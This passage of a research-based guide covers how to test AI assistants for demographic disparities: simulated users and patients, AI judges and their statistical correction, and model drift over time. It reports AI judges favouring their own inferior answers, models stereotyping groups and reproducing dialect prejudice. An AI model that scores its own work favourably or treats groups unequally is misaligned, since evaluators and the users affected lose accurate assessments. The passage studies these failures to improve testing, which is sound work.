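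The American comparison doesn't separate dialect from race. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White speakers of one dialect and Black speakers of the other, and left out people who said they used a mixture. The contrast may therefore be sharper than the one between White and Black customers in general.

In a separate experiment on all 115 retail tasks, the researchers kept the same agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers could not tell whether the newer model was better at the role or had seen the benchmark in training. The difference of 8.9 percentage points was almost as large as the gap between the two dialects.

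### What real customers do differently

The transcripts show how simulated customers differ from people, and where the two dialect groups differ from each other.

| | Simulated customer | Standard American English | African American Vernacular English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's turns with "please", "thank you" or similar | 39.2% | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| Customer's turns with a question | 18.8% | 11.6% | 10.0% |
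| Words per customer turn | 13.4 | 12.6 | 12.4 |
| Tasks with the right action but wrong details | 32.2% | 25.2% | 39.0% |
| Tasks with a required action missing | 17.8% | 18.5% | 23.0% |
| Tasks with required information missing or wrong in the replies | 31.4% | 16.2% | 15.5% |

Simulated customers were about twice as polite as people and asked more questions. But the two dialect groups were almost equally polite, so politeness can't explain why the agent served one of them worse. The dialects differ most in wrong details, such as exchanging the wrong item. To explain that difference, someone would have to examine which phrases the agent misread, and these can't be identified by counting polite words and questions.

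Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind and judged who was at fault. They blamed the agent in 48.9% of the simulated conversations and 24.5% of the human ones, and the customer in 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively. They attribute the difference to simulated customers following their instructions more precisely or adapting more readily to the agent, so the agent more often causes the failure. Human customers misunderstand things or do only part of the task.

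*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* gives an example in which a human and GPT-4o each play a customer who wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for identification, the human typed only a name and postcode, and the agent's lookup failed. Later the human could not say which order was involved. GPT-4o answered in full sentences and explained at once that it did not have the order number. It finished in three turns, while the human took eight. Across all the conversations, 29% of human turns had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

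A company that studied only failures with simulated users would mostly find mistakes in the agent's execution. It could fix all of them and still have an agent that copes badly with a vague or impatient customer.

### When the customer makes the mistake

If customers cause most of the failures, the system might not seem responsible for the gap between dialects. For example, an agent can't refund the right lamp if the customer names the wrong one.

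Dealing with unclear requests is part of a service agent's job. A good shop assistant asks which lamp the customer means. Bean and colleagues similarly argue that a chatbot that advises patients will need to question them as doctors do, because patients may not know which symptoms matter. An agent that can't do this gives worse service to any group whose requests are more often unclear.

Blame is also hard to assign. When a customer who has bought two lamps writes "the lamp", one reader may blame the customer for being vague and another the agent for guessing. It would be more useful to compare the agent with a competent human assistant serving the same customers. If the human served both demographic groups equally well and the AI agent did not, the agent would be responsible for the gap, whoever made the first mistake.

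Some customer errors come from the test's written instructions. In one task in the shopping study, the customer's card had too little credit, and the instructions listed a series of fallbacks in case the agent refused the first request. A participant can misread instructions like these, whereas a real customer already knows what they want. If one group misread the instructions more often, the measured gap would be larger than the one real customers experience. Researchers could check for this by asking participants to explain the task in their own words before they start. Seshadri and colleagues do not break down who was at fault by dialect, so we can't tell from their figures how much of the gap came from customer errors, or why those errors occurred.

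### Simulated patients

Bean and colleagues compared simulated and real users in medicine, where mistakes can be dangerous. Using ten everyday medical scenarios, they asked 1,298 people in Britain what condition the patient might have and what kind of care to seek, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the participant, for 300 conversations.

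| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated participants with a chatbot | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real participants with a chatbot | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

Subtracting the same amount from every simulated score would not correct the overestimate, because simulated and real participants did not find the same scenarios difficult. When participants chose a level of care, a scenario that was ten points easier than another for simulated participants was only two or three points easier for real ones. When they named conditions, there was no relationship between the two. Simulated participants were also too consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario, all ten chose the right level of care or all ten chose a wrong one.

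Real participants often gave the chatbot too little information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the first message contained only part of what was needed. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds or more of conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer.

The comparison shows that simulated patients can be poor substitutes even for the population as a whole, so simulation is unlikely to measure differences within that population accurately. The comparison did not test whether simulated patients were worse substitutes for some groups than for others.

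It also matters which people the simulated users are compared with. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) compared its simulated patients with three doctors who played patients, and GPT-4o came closest to them. But doctors know which symptoms to mention, so a simulated patient could match them well and still be a poor substitute for someone without medical training.

### Simulated groups and stereotypes

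The simulated shopper had no demographic group. An obvious remedy is to state one in the prompt, such as "a 60-year-old Black woman from Georgia". Most of the evidence on the effects of doing this comes from surveys, where researchers can compare a model's answers with those of thousands of real people.

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave four models the demographic profiles of real survey respondents and asked the models to predict each person's answers. They used ten questions from an American survey of social attitudes and 16 from a survey of values in 63 countries. For comparison, they built a lookup table that returned the most common answer among other people with similar demographics. On the American questions, the table was right 58.9% of the time and the best model matched it. On the values questions, the table was right about 39% of the time and the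 models were 11 to 22 points worse.

The models also exaggerated the differences between groups. Chen and colleagues measured these differences by how much of the variation in answers group membership explains.

share explained = variation between groups ÷ total variation

The share ranges from 0, where knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their answer, to 1, where it predicts the answer perfectly. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks in the real survey, but up to 67% in the models' answers. Support for government provision differed by less than five points between people with different levels of education, while one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced a difference of 74 points.

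Across all the questions, Sonnet's gaps between groups were typically 2.3 times the real size in the American survey and 2.5 times in the international one. It also misidentified the most extreme group in half of the American comparisons and 72% of the international ones. The larger models stereotyped at least as much as the smaller ones.

These failures are easy to miss if a researcher checks only the totals, because the models could reproduce the overall spread of answers quite well when asked for probabilities instead of a single answer. In a disparity test, the same tendency to exaggerate could produce a gap that doesn't exist among real users. But this evidence is about opinions, and a model that exaggerates how politics affects views on banking may not exaggerate how differently older people go about returning a lamp.

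In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) tested whether errors cancel when a researcher compares two groups. Six models answered 60 survey questions as random people from each of 12 countries. Much of the error was the same in every country, so it disappeared from the comparisons. But the average error in the gap between two countries was still 16.6 percentage points, only slightly less than the 19.9 points for a single country. Zerhoudi counted a gap as wrong if it was clearly more than ten points from the real one. About half of the comparisons were too uncertain to judge, and 63.7% of the rest were wrong.

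Using several simulators and trusting them when they agree helps only a little. When Zerhoudi set aside the 20% of comparisons on which the models disagreed most, 54.8% of the remaining comparisons that could be judged were still wrong. Models can agree because they make the same mistake, and if that mistake affects one country more than another, it distorts the gap between the countries without causing any disagreement.

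### Better prompts and newer simulators

Changing the prompt can make simulated users more realistic for some groups. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated shopper to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but rose by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. The two groups ended up almost level, at about 15 and 14 points respectively, but about a third of the narrowing came from the simulation getting worse for speakers of Standard American English.

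The researchers also gave the simulated shopper a typical name and a home city in India, Kenya or Nigeria. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for Indian participants, rose by 8.6 for Kenyans and barely changed for Nigerians. The researchers needed data from real people to discover that the same change helped in one country and did harm in another.

More detailed instructions can also make a simulated user less realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* reports a small experiment in which a simulated customer was told to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. It became less polite, as intended, but expressed uncertainty about twice as often as real people. The calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

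The shopping study used one agent, from May 2024, on one kind of task. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* made a larger comparison with a newer agent, GPT-5.2, and included airline bookings. Most general-purpose simulators still made the agent look better than it was. The agent succeeded with 63.6% of real people and up to 77.8% of simulated ones. GPT-4o gave one of the best results as the customer, with a calibration error of 9.6 points, not much more than the 8.1 points between two batches of human participants. GPT-5.1, a newer model, had an error of 17.2 points. But these figures describe a mostly White, English-speaking American panel as a whole, so they don't show whether GPT-4o would come as close for each group within it.

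Developers have since built simulators that seem much more human. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) describes a program that writes varied personalities for simulated customers and keeps those who behave most like customers in real conversations. Human judges took these simulated customers for people 80.4% of the time, about as often as they did real people. The figure for the standard simulator was 46.5%. An agent trained partly on the new conversations succeeded in 36.4% of live chats with people, compared with 29.5% for one trained on the old kind. There were only 239 chats in total, so a raw difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

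An AI can seem human without representing a particular group. One of the program's personalities is a "forgetful elder". Such a customer might convince any judge, but a tester who used it to represent older people would be assuming the difference the test was supposed to measure.

Checks by group are more common for simulated survey respondents, and they show why an overall score isn't enough. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) measured how closely the relationships between people's characteristics and their simulated answers matched those in real answers, with 1 as perfect agreement. Its best simulator scored 0.85 overall and 0.90 for people aged 20 to 39, but 0.69 for those aged 55 to 69 and 0.40 for conservatives. The last figure is very uncertain because the sample included only 215 conservatives.

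*UserArena* (2026), a benchmark for shopping agents, compares real and simulated shoppers within groups and requires at least 30 real sessions per group. It groups shoppers by behaviour, such as how often they buy, but the same procedure would work for age or dialect if a shop had that information.

Simulators tend to improve when they draw on data from real people instead of demographic labels. In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026), profiles built from people's answers to the same survey gave the closest match, and the advantage was clearest for small groups. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) applies a similar approach to chatbots, using a model to describe each simulated user from a real conversation. This avoids guessing how older customers talk, but it requires real conversations with them. The groups hardest to recruit for a test are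 likely to be missing from this data too.

### Finding faults without measuring gaps

A simulated user can reveal a fault even if it doesn't represent any real users. Suppose a simulated customer leaves out an order number and the agent refunds somebody else's purchase. A developer can reproduce and fix that fault without knowing how many real customers leave out their order numbers or which groups they belong to.

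Some simulators have this more modest purpose. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) judges its simulated callers partly by how well they expose weaknesses in a customer-service agent. *SAGE* (2025) warns that simulated users may under-represent or stereotype minorities, and uses the simulated users' attributes mainly to stress-test agents rather than to reproduce a population.

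When an AI plays the user, finding no faults is much weaker evidence than finding some. The agent acted on wrong details less often with the simulated shopper than with speakers of African American Vernacular English, so a test that relied on the simulated shopper could miss some of the failures that affect those speakers most.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* recommends using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks. For a disparity test, simulation can help the researcher choose those tasks and remove obvious faults before recruiting anyone. It can't reduce the number of people needed to measure the gap between groups unless the researcher already knows how large the simulation's error is for each group.

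## Can an AI judge the output?

A program can check whether an assistant refunded the right item, but not whether its reply was helpful, rude or unsafe. Testers who don't want to pay human raters to assess this can use an AI judge, which is a language model whose prompt contains the reply and a scoring rule, such as "pass the reply if it answers the question and is not condescending". The prompt usually also includes the user's message. The judge returns a pass, a fail or a rating, and the tester compares average scores across demographic groups. In a pairwise test, the judge instead picks the better of two replies.

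### When human raters disagree

Researchers usually check an AI judge by comparing its scores with people's, but people disagree with one another, partly along group lines. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) describes a conversation in which a user suggests looking for "the lynching tree" and a chatbot cheerfully offers to wait. Of 104 raters in the United States, 61 called the conversation unsafe, including 70% of the 23 Black raters and 36% of the 25 White raters. So did 67% of raters from Generation X or older and 55% of those from Generation Z, and women did so slightly more often than men. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common such splits are.

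Average differences between groups can be much smaller. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) analysed 971 people's ratings of Reddit comments, tweets and workplace emails. Black raters scored the Reddit comments as more offensive than White raters did, but only by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Men and women hardly differed. Asian raters rated the emails slightly less polite than the average rater did, and Black raters rated them slightly more polite. An AI judge's ratings can therefore be close to every group's on average but badly wrong for the few replies that matter most to one group.

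Expert raters don't settle whether an output is biased. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) compared safety ratings of AI-generated images and found differences by age, gender and ethnicity. Ordinary raters and experts often disagreed about images that reflected bias, the kind that matters most in a disparity test. A rater's country can also affect their ratings, which is why the Singapore test recruited people from nine Asian countries.

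Measuring these differences takes many raters per item. *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Diverse Evaluation Data* (2023) had 40 people rate each of 990 chatbot conversations, then repeated the ratings four months later with a mostly different panel. With the three raters per item that many studies can afford, a difference between groups looks like ordinary noise.

When groups disagree, the "correct" answer set by majority vote depends on who is on the panel. If 80% of the raters of the lynching conversation were White and 20% Black, and each group voted as it did in the study, about 43% would call it unsafe. With equal numbers from each group, 53% would, making "unsafe" the majority answer.

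The tester should therefore decide in advance whose judgment counts. If the question is whether a reply insults older people, older people's ratings are the obvious standard. If the question is whether the reply gives the right opening hours, the rater's group should not matter. When people disagree about whose ratings to use, the tester can report the gap separately for each group of raters. If the gap appears in every group's ratings, the conclusion that it exists doesn't depend on which group is chosen.

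### How a judge's errors change the gap

As with simulated users, an error that shifts every group's score by the same amount leaves the gap intact.

However, a judge can be equally accurate for both groups and still shift their scores by different amounts. Its pass rate depends on its sensitivity (the share of good replies it passes) and its specificity (the share of bad replies it fails).

pass rate = share of good replies × sensitivity + share of bad replies × (1 − specificity)

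Suppose an AI judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% for both groups. If 90% of the replies to Group A are good, the judge passes 84% of all replies to that group. If 60% of the replies to Group B are good, it passes 66%. The measured gap is therefore 18 points, although the real gap is 30.

measured gap = real gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With these figures, the formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a judge's pass rate that is too high when fewer than 75% of replies are good and too low when more than 75% are. A judge that is equally accurate for every group therefore makes the worst-served group look better served than it is, but it can't create a gap where none exists.

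An AI judge whose accuracy differs by group can create a disparity that isn't in the replies. Suppose 80% of replies to each group are good, and the judge wrongly passes 30% of the bad replies to each. If it passes 90% of the good replies to Group A but only 80% of those to Group B, perhaps because replies to Group B contain unfamiliar expressions, its overall pass rates are 78% for Group A and 70% for Group B, an eight-point gap caused entirely by the judge.

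*The Biased Oracle* (2025) reports what may be the opposite error. Human raters saw a difference in empathy between GPT-4o's medical replies to two demographic groups, while GPT and Claude judges found no significant difference. But there were only four raters, all from the research team, so it is unclear whether the raters or the judges were wrong.

### Whose judgments an AI judge reproduces

AI judges can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) compared 54 AI judges with human ratings of 1,994 items and classed 27 of them as performing at human level. That is a good reason to use an AI judge for routine scoring.

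An AI judge's overall agreement with human raters can hide which raters it agrees with, because pooling their labels into one removes the minority view before the comparison. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), which studied judges of software documentation, warns that when raters disagree, comparing a judge with one pooled label often makes it appear to match or surpass people.

Occhipinti and colleagues avoided this by comparing the full spread of ratings. They had 23 openly available models rate the same texts as the human raters, and recorded the probability each model gave to each of the five possible ratings. They calculated how close these probabilities were to the ratings from each demographic group.

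similarity = 1 − (average number of steps the ratings would have to move ÷ 4)

In one case, four men and four women rated the offensiveness of a comment about laws on women's bodies. The men's ratings were 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the women's were 1, 1, 3 and 5. Both sets average 2.5, but the ratings must move one step on average to turn one set into the other, so the similarity is only 0.75.

Without any demographic instruction, all the models trained to follow instructions matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones. On average, their similarity to White raters was 0.047 higher than their similarity to Black raters, equivalent to moving about a fifth of the ratings by one step. The models also matched college-educated raters best, but matched men and women equally well.

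*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found a similar pattern in judgments of what is legally reasonable. The models' answers were closer to those of White people, more educated people, men and older people. The differences were modest but consistent. The two studies used different tasks, and their results agree on race and education but not on sex.

In the study by Occhipinti and colleagues, telling AI judges to rate a text as a member of a particular group would, such as a Black woman, usually made their ratings less similar to that group's when the match was already poor. Telling instruction-trained judges to answer as Black raters reduced their similarity to real Black raters by 0.033 on average and by 0.074 on offensiveness. For Black women, the drop on offensiveness was 0.087.

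The judges exaggerated differences, much as simulated survey respondents do. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters scored offensiveness 0.052 above the average, but telling the judges to answer as a Black person raised their scores by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet telling the judges to answer as a woman raised their scores by 0.039. The same kind of prompt helped for every racial and gender group when the researchers used versions of the models from before instruction training, so instruction training may be the cause.

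These models had at most 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and the texts were all in English. Larger models matched people better overall but did not respond better to demographic instructions. The results may not hold for the largest commercial judges, but they are a good reason to check that such an instruction works before relying on it.

### Dialect and non-native writing

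An AI judge that is biased against how a group writes can distort a test even if it scores only the assistant's replies, because it normally reads the user's messages too. The best direct comparison of AI and human judges is a study from Japan, *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026). It used emails by learners of Japanese and versions that native speakers had rewritten with the same content. Each of 1,536 native speakers rated the writer of one email, and six AI judges rated the writers of 145 pairs of emails.

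| Gap between native and non-native writers, on a five-point scale | Human raters | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Status (intelligent, competent, educated) | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Solidarity (approachable, trustworthy, considerate) | 0.49 | 0.22 |

All six AI judges gave non-native writers lower scores on all three measures, although they weren't told who had written the emails. The gap in their solidarity scores was smaller than the gap in the human raters' scores. The AI judges also scored learners differently depending on their first language, while the human raters showed no significant difference. An AI judge may therefore create a gap between, say, Korean and French speakers that Japanese readers would not produce.

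Agreement with human raters is also the wrong goal for an AI judge. The raters judged writers less intelligent because of how they wrote in a second language, so an AI judge that matched them perfectly would reproduce their prejudice. The AI judges' explanations would not reveal this prejudice, because they seldom mentioned competence even when the judges' competence scores differed.

The evidence on dialect is less direct. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six models favoured continuations in Standard American English even when the preceding text was in African American English. Grammar triggered this preference more strongly than other features of the dialect. The study did not ask the models to score replies, but a judge with the same preference might penalise an assistant for answering customers in their own dialect.

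Language also affects how well AI judges perform. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that pairwise judges did better in European languages than in Asian and African ones, especially on cultural and social subjects. When two answers were in different languages, most judges favoured the English one, whether or not it was correct. A tester comparing service in English and Swahili should therefore not ask such a judge to compare the two replies directly. The comparison format also affected the results of the accent study.

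### Self-preference and shared mistakes

An AI judge may favour its own replies, either because it is biased or because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves* (2025) separates the two cases by using questions with checkable answers, and counts the preference as harmful only when the judge's own answer is worse.

Even that measure can mislead, because a judge that could not answer a question may also be unable to recognise the right answer. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this by replacing the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counting only the extra votes the judge gave its own. In one test, Gemma 2 gave its own inferior answers an average of 43.5% of the vote, and 22.9 points of that remained after the control. A version of Qwen 2.5 gave its own wrong answers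 30% of the vote, but gave other models' wrong answers even more. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

Judges' self-preference persists in newer models. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models, and self-preference was one of only three that had strengthened. It doesn't appear in every task, however. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) asked five leading models to predict how well research ideas would work and found no sign that their predictions were more optimistic for their own ideas. Predicting a number is a different task from choosing between two pieces of text, so the results need not conflict.

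Self-preference should have little effect on a disparity test of a single system. If the same model writes the replies to every group, any bonus for its style largely cancels out when the groups are compared. The bonus matters if the system uses different models for different groups, for example one for English and another for Vietnamese.

A more serious problem is that the judge can share the assistant's mistakes. If both misread a customer's phrase in African American Vernacular English in the same way, the judge will pass the wrong answer. These errors occur mainly with the group whose phrasing both models misread, so the test misses the disparity it was meant to find.

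Choosing a judge from another company offers only limited protection against shared mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. 100 people had already answered each question, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. The correlation between two models' mistakes would be 0 if the mistakes were unrelated and 1 if they were identical. It averaged 0.39 for models from different companies and 0.44 for the two pairs from the same company. The highest correlation, 0.60, was for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies.

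### Correcting AI scores with a human sample

The standard repair keeps the AI judge but has people check a random sample of its scores. With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as 0, the correction is:

corrected pass rate = AI pass rate on all outputs − average of (AI score − human score) in the checked sample

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. In the following invented example, the AI judge passes 90% of replies to both groups, so the raw scores show no gap.

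| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| AI pass rate | 90% | 90% |
| Checked replies that only the AI passes | 5% | 11% |
| Checked replies that only the human passes | 3% | 2% |
| Human pass rate minus AI pass rate | −2 points | −9 points |
| Corrected separately for each group | 88% | 81% |
| Corrected with one average for both groups | 84.5% | 84.5% |

Correcting each group separately shows a seven-point gap. A single correction of 5.5 points gets the overall average right but leaves the gap at zero, because subtracting the same number from both groups cannot change the difference between them.

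Each group therefore needs its own human sample, and that is expensive. If the judge has scored so many replies that chance in its own pass rate hardly matters, the formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) for the variance of a corrected rate reduces to:

variance ≈ (*d* − *b*²) ÷ *m*

Here *d* is the share of checked replies on which the AI and the human disagree, *b* is the difference between their pass rates and *m* is the number of human labels. For Group A, *d* is 0.08 and *b* is 0.02. For Group B, *d* is 0.13 and *b* is 0.09. With 100 labels per group, the seven-point gap between the two values of *b* has a margin of error of about nine points, so the test can't rule out that the AI treats the groups equally.

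With the AI judge, a tester needs about 320 human labels per group for an 80% chance of detecting this gap. Without it, the tester would need about 415, so thousands of AI scores reduce the human work by less than a quarter. Testing 24 intersectional groups would take about 7,700 human labels, or three times as many with three raters per reply.

A weaker judge saves even less. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared AI judges' scores with workers' ratings of AI output. The scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in those ratings (*R*² = 0.085), which limits how much they can reduce the uncertainty.

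largest possible reduction in standard error = 1 − √(1 − *R*²)

That comes to about 4%. The corrected averages were accurate, but the researchers got similar accuracy without the judge by predicting one constant for every rating. An accurate average is therefore not evidence that the judge adds information. Kohli cites a proof that, even with a better judge, no correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half unless the judge is more capable than the system under test.

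Skipping the correction is worse, because ordinary statistical tests on uncorrected scores can report differences that don't exist. They did so in simulations for *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), while the corrected tests kept false alarms near the intended rate. The software the paper describes requires at least 15 human labels before it reports results. That minimum is far too low to find most disparities, since 15 labels per group in the example above would give a margin of error of about 23 points.

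Estimates for a small group can borrow information from the other groups, but *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* (2025) warns that methods that do this through strong assumptions can give very precise but wrong answers. In a disparity test, assuming that the judge errs similarly for every group would ignore differences in its errors that could create or hide a disparity.

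Correcting the AI's scores also doesn't resolve whose judgment should count, because it moves them towards the scores of the people who checked the sample. If nearly all of those people are White graduates, the corrected result will reflect their views, however many replies they checked.

### Several judges at once

Another proposal is to use several AI judges and combine their scores. In *Benchmarking LLM Fairness*, Jonnalagadda (2025) gives each judge a role, such as checking for unequal treatment or trying to provoke biased answers. In the reported tests, adding judges increased the share of biased drafts detected, which levelled off at three to five judges.

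That measure counts a draft as detected if any judge flags it, so adding a judge can never lower it, even if the new judge flags drafts at random. Combining the judges' scores can also hide a low score from one of them. One version of the system gives the judge of demographic fairness a weight of 0.4 and two others 0.3 each, and sets a threshold of 0.75. A draft that scores only 0.4 for demographic fairness but a perfect 1 on the other two gets 0.76, above the threshold.

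A panel of judges with the same task is easier to evaluate. If their mistakes were independent, nine judges who are each right about two-thirds of the time would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. Kohli measured how far real judges fall short of independence by calculating how many independent judges would provide as much information as the panel.

effective number of judges = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × average correlation between their mistakes]

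The denominator is the design effect from the discussion of sample size, applied to judges instead of tasks. Nine judges (*k* = 9) with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of questions, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456.

Still, when all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the majority when any of them disagreed. Disagreement is therefore useful for choosing which replies people should check. In Kohli's data, checking the 681 disputed questions would have covered about nine in ten of the panel's mistakes.

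The remaining mistakes could matter more in a disparity test because a mistake that all the models share may affect one group more than another, as with simulated survey respondents. A tester therefore needs to check a random sample of the unanimous verdicts for each group, as well as the disputed ones, and weight the results by how common each kind is. Agreement between the models deserves more trust if the unanimous verdicts turn out to be right about equally often for every group.

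## Why a test result stops being true

A bank tests its assistant in September and finds that it serves men and women equally well. The argument for repeating the test a year later has four premises:

1. The result describes one system, one population of users and one date.
2. The system and its users can change.
3. A change can affect some groups more than others, which alters the gap between them.
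4. Nothing in the old result shows that this has happened.

If all four are true, the bank can't tell from last year's result whether the assistant still serves both groups equally. The result may still be correct, because a change that affects both groups equally doesn't alter the gap between them. The argument therefore needs evidence that systems change and that the changes affect groups unequally.

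### Results that outlast their systems

People often forget, when they report a test result, that it covers only the system tested. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a statement that large language models achieve 68%. The present tense turns a measurement of particular models into a claim about large language models in general, a group that keeps changing.

Some claims go out of date faster than others. A single new release can overturn a ranking of models, according to the same paper, while a finding about whether students trust AI may stay informative for much longer. An old result can also be the best evidence available, for example when a court is deciding whether a hiring tool discriminated in 2024 and needs a test of the version used then.

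Published evaluations are often out of date when they appear. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 evaluations of language models and found that the median model was 474 days old at publication. The yearly median rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 in 2026, and more than two-thirds of the 2026 evaluations covered models at least a year old.

Some users switch models much faster. Cawley (2026), in *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*, reports a half-life of six weeks for models in data from Vercel, which hosts web applications. Most of the traffic went to models less than two months old. Vercel's customers are largely software developers, who can switch models easily. Other organisations are slower. British police, for example, were still using an old version of Cognitec's face-search program when the National Physical Laboratory tested it.

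### Version drift and product drift

A company that buys access to a language model selects it by an identifier, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, but the provider decides which model that name refers to and how it runs. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of change. In version drift, the model keeps its name but the provider changes how it runs the model, for example by altering its infrastructure, a safety filter or a default setting. In product drift, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name or a role.

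Providers acknowledge changing both their models and the systems around them. OpenAI says that its infrastructure changes a few times a year and that this can change the same model's output. In July 2026 Anthropic returned its Fable 5 model to service with a new safety filter but unchanged parameters. On 8 October 2026 Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so customers who used the old name got a different model.

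Facchini tested four models in September 2025 and found a year later that only one was still available under the same name and through the same service.

| Model tested in September 2025 | What happened to it | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | Still available in September 2026, with shutdown due on 14 January 2027 | 3 months, although OpenAI's stated period is 6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | Google shut it down on 1 June 2026 | About 3.5 months, with no stated minimum |
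| Mistral Large, November 2024 version | Mistral retired it on 31 May 2026 | 3 months, although Mistral's stated period is 6 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Together AI, the platform Facchini used to reach it, withdrew it from its on-demand service on 14 May 2026 | Facchini found only a removal date |

The stated notice periods for generally available models ranged from none to six months. All were shorter than the year for which New York City accepts a bias audit of a hiring tool. Facchini found no contract that guaranteed a stable model, and the notice periods appear in documentation that the provider can edit at any time. This part of the study covers the public documents of six companies, which one person coded with help from a language model. Large customers may have negotiated better terms.

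### The same founders a year later

Facchini also measured whether the models' preferences changed. In each call, Facchini asked a model to act as an experienced venture capitalist and decide whether to invest in a startup and, if so, how many euros. The pitch was for a language-learning app, and only the founder's name, pronouns and university varied between calls.

Each of the 36 names signalled a woman or a man from one of six origins: White American, French, Han Chinese, Latinx, Kurdish or Roma. Half the founders had attended an elite university (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) and half a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Combining every name with every university made 216 founders. Each model assessed each founder 25 times, which took 5,400 calls per run. The three waves took place in September 2025, September 2026 and October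 2026. The last wave added five other pitches, which brought the total to 248,400 calls.

The study focuses on the preference for graduates of elite universities because it is large and appears in every model, so a change in it should be easier to distinguish from chance. Facchini does not claim that the preference is unfair.

The study reports each preference as Cohen's *d*, which compares the gap between two groups with how much individual amounts vary.

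*d* = (average amount for one group − average amount for the other) ÷ standard deviation

In September 2025 GPT-4.1 gave graduates of elite universities €16,950 more on average than other founders. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an amount from the average, was about €36,000, so *d* was 0.47. A year later the gap was €12,966 and *d* was 0.37. If the amounts followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen elite graduate would have received more than a randomly chosen other founder 63% of the time in the first wave and 60% in the second.

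| Effect on the amount from GPT-4.1, as *d* | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| French name, compared with White American | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Roma name, compared with White American | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Woman, compared with man | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Chinese university, compared with American | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
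| British university, compared with American | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The advantage of a French name and most of the disadvantage of a British university disappeared. Almost all the fall in the elite premium came from the American universities, where Harvard's advantage over Utah shrank from €29,269 to €17,629. The gaps between elite and other universities in Britain and China hardly changed.

Facchini tested nine effects together and found that the pattern had changed (*p* = 0.005). The evidence that any single effect changed is weaker. The changes for French names and elite universities are significant if each response is treated as independent. But the 5,400 responses involve only 36 names, so they are clustered, like several tasks done by one tester. When Facchini allowed for this and corrected for the nine comparisons, no single change remained significant (corrected *p* = 0.131 for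 French names and 0.585 for elite universities).

The five origin effects are also all measured against White American names, so all five could have fallen because GPT-4.1 began treating the six White American founders slightly more favorably. Nobody checked how people perceive the names, and each origin had only six, so one unusual name could noticeably affect the result.

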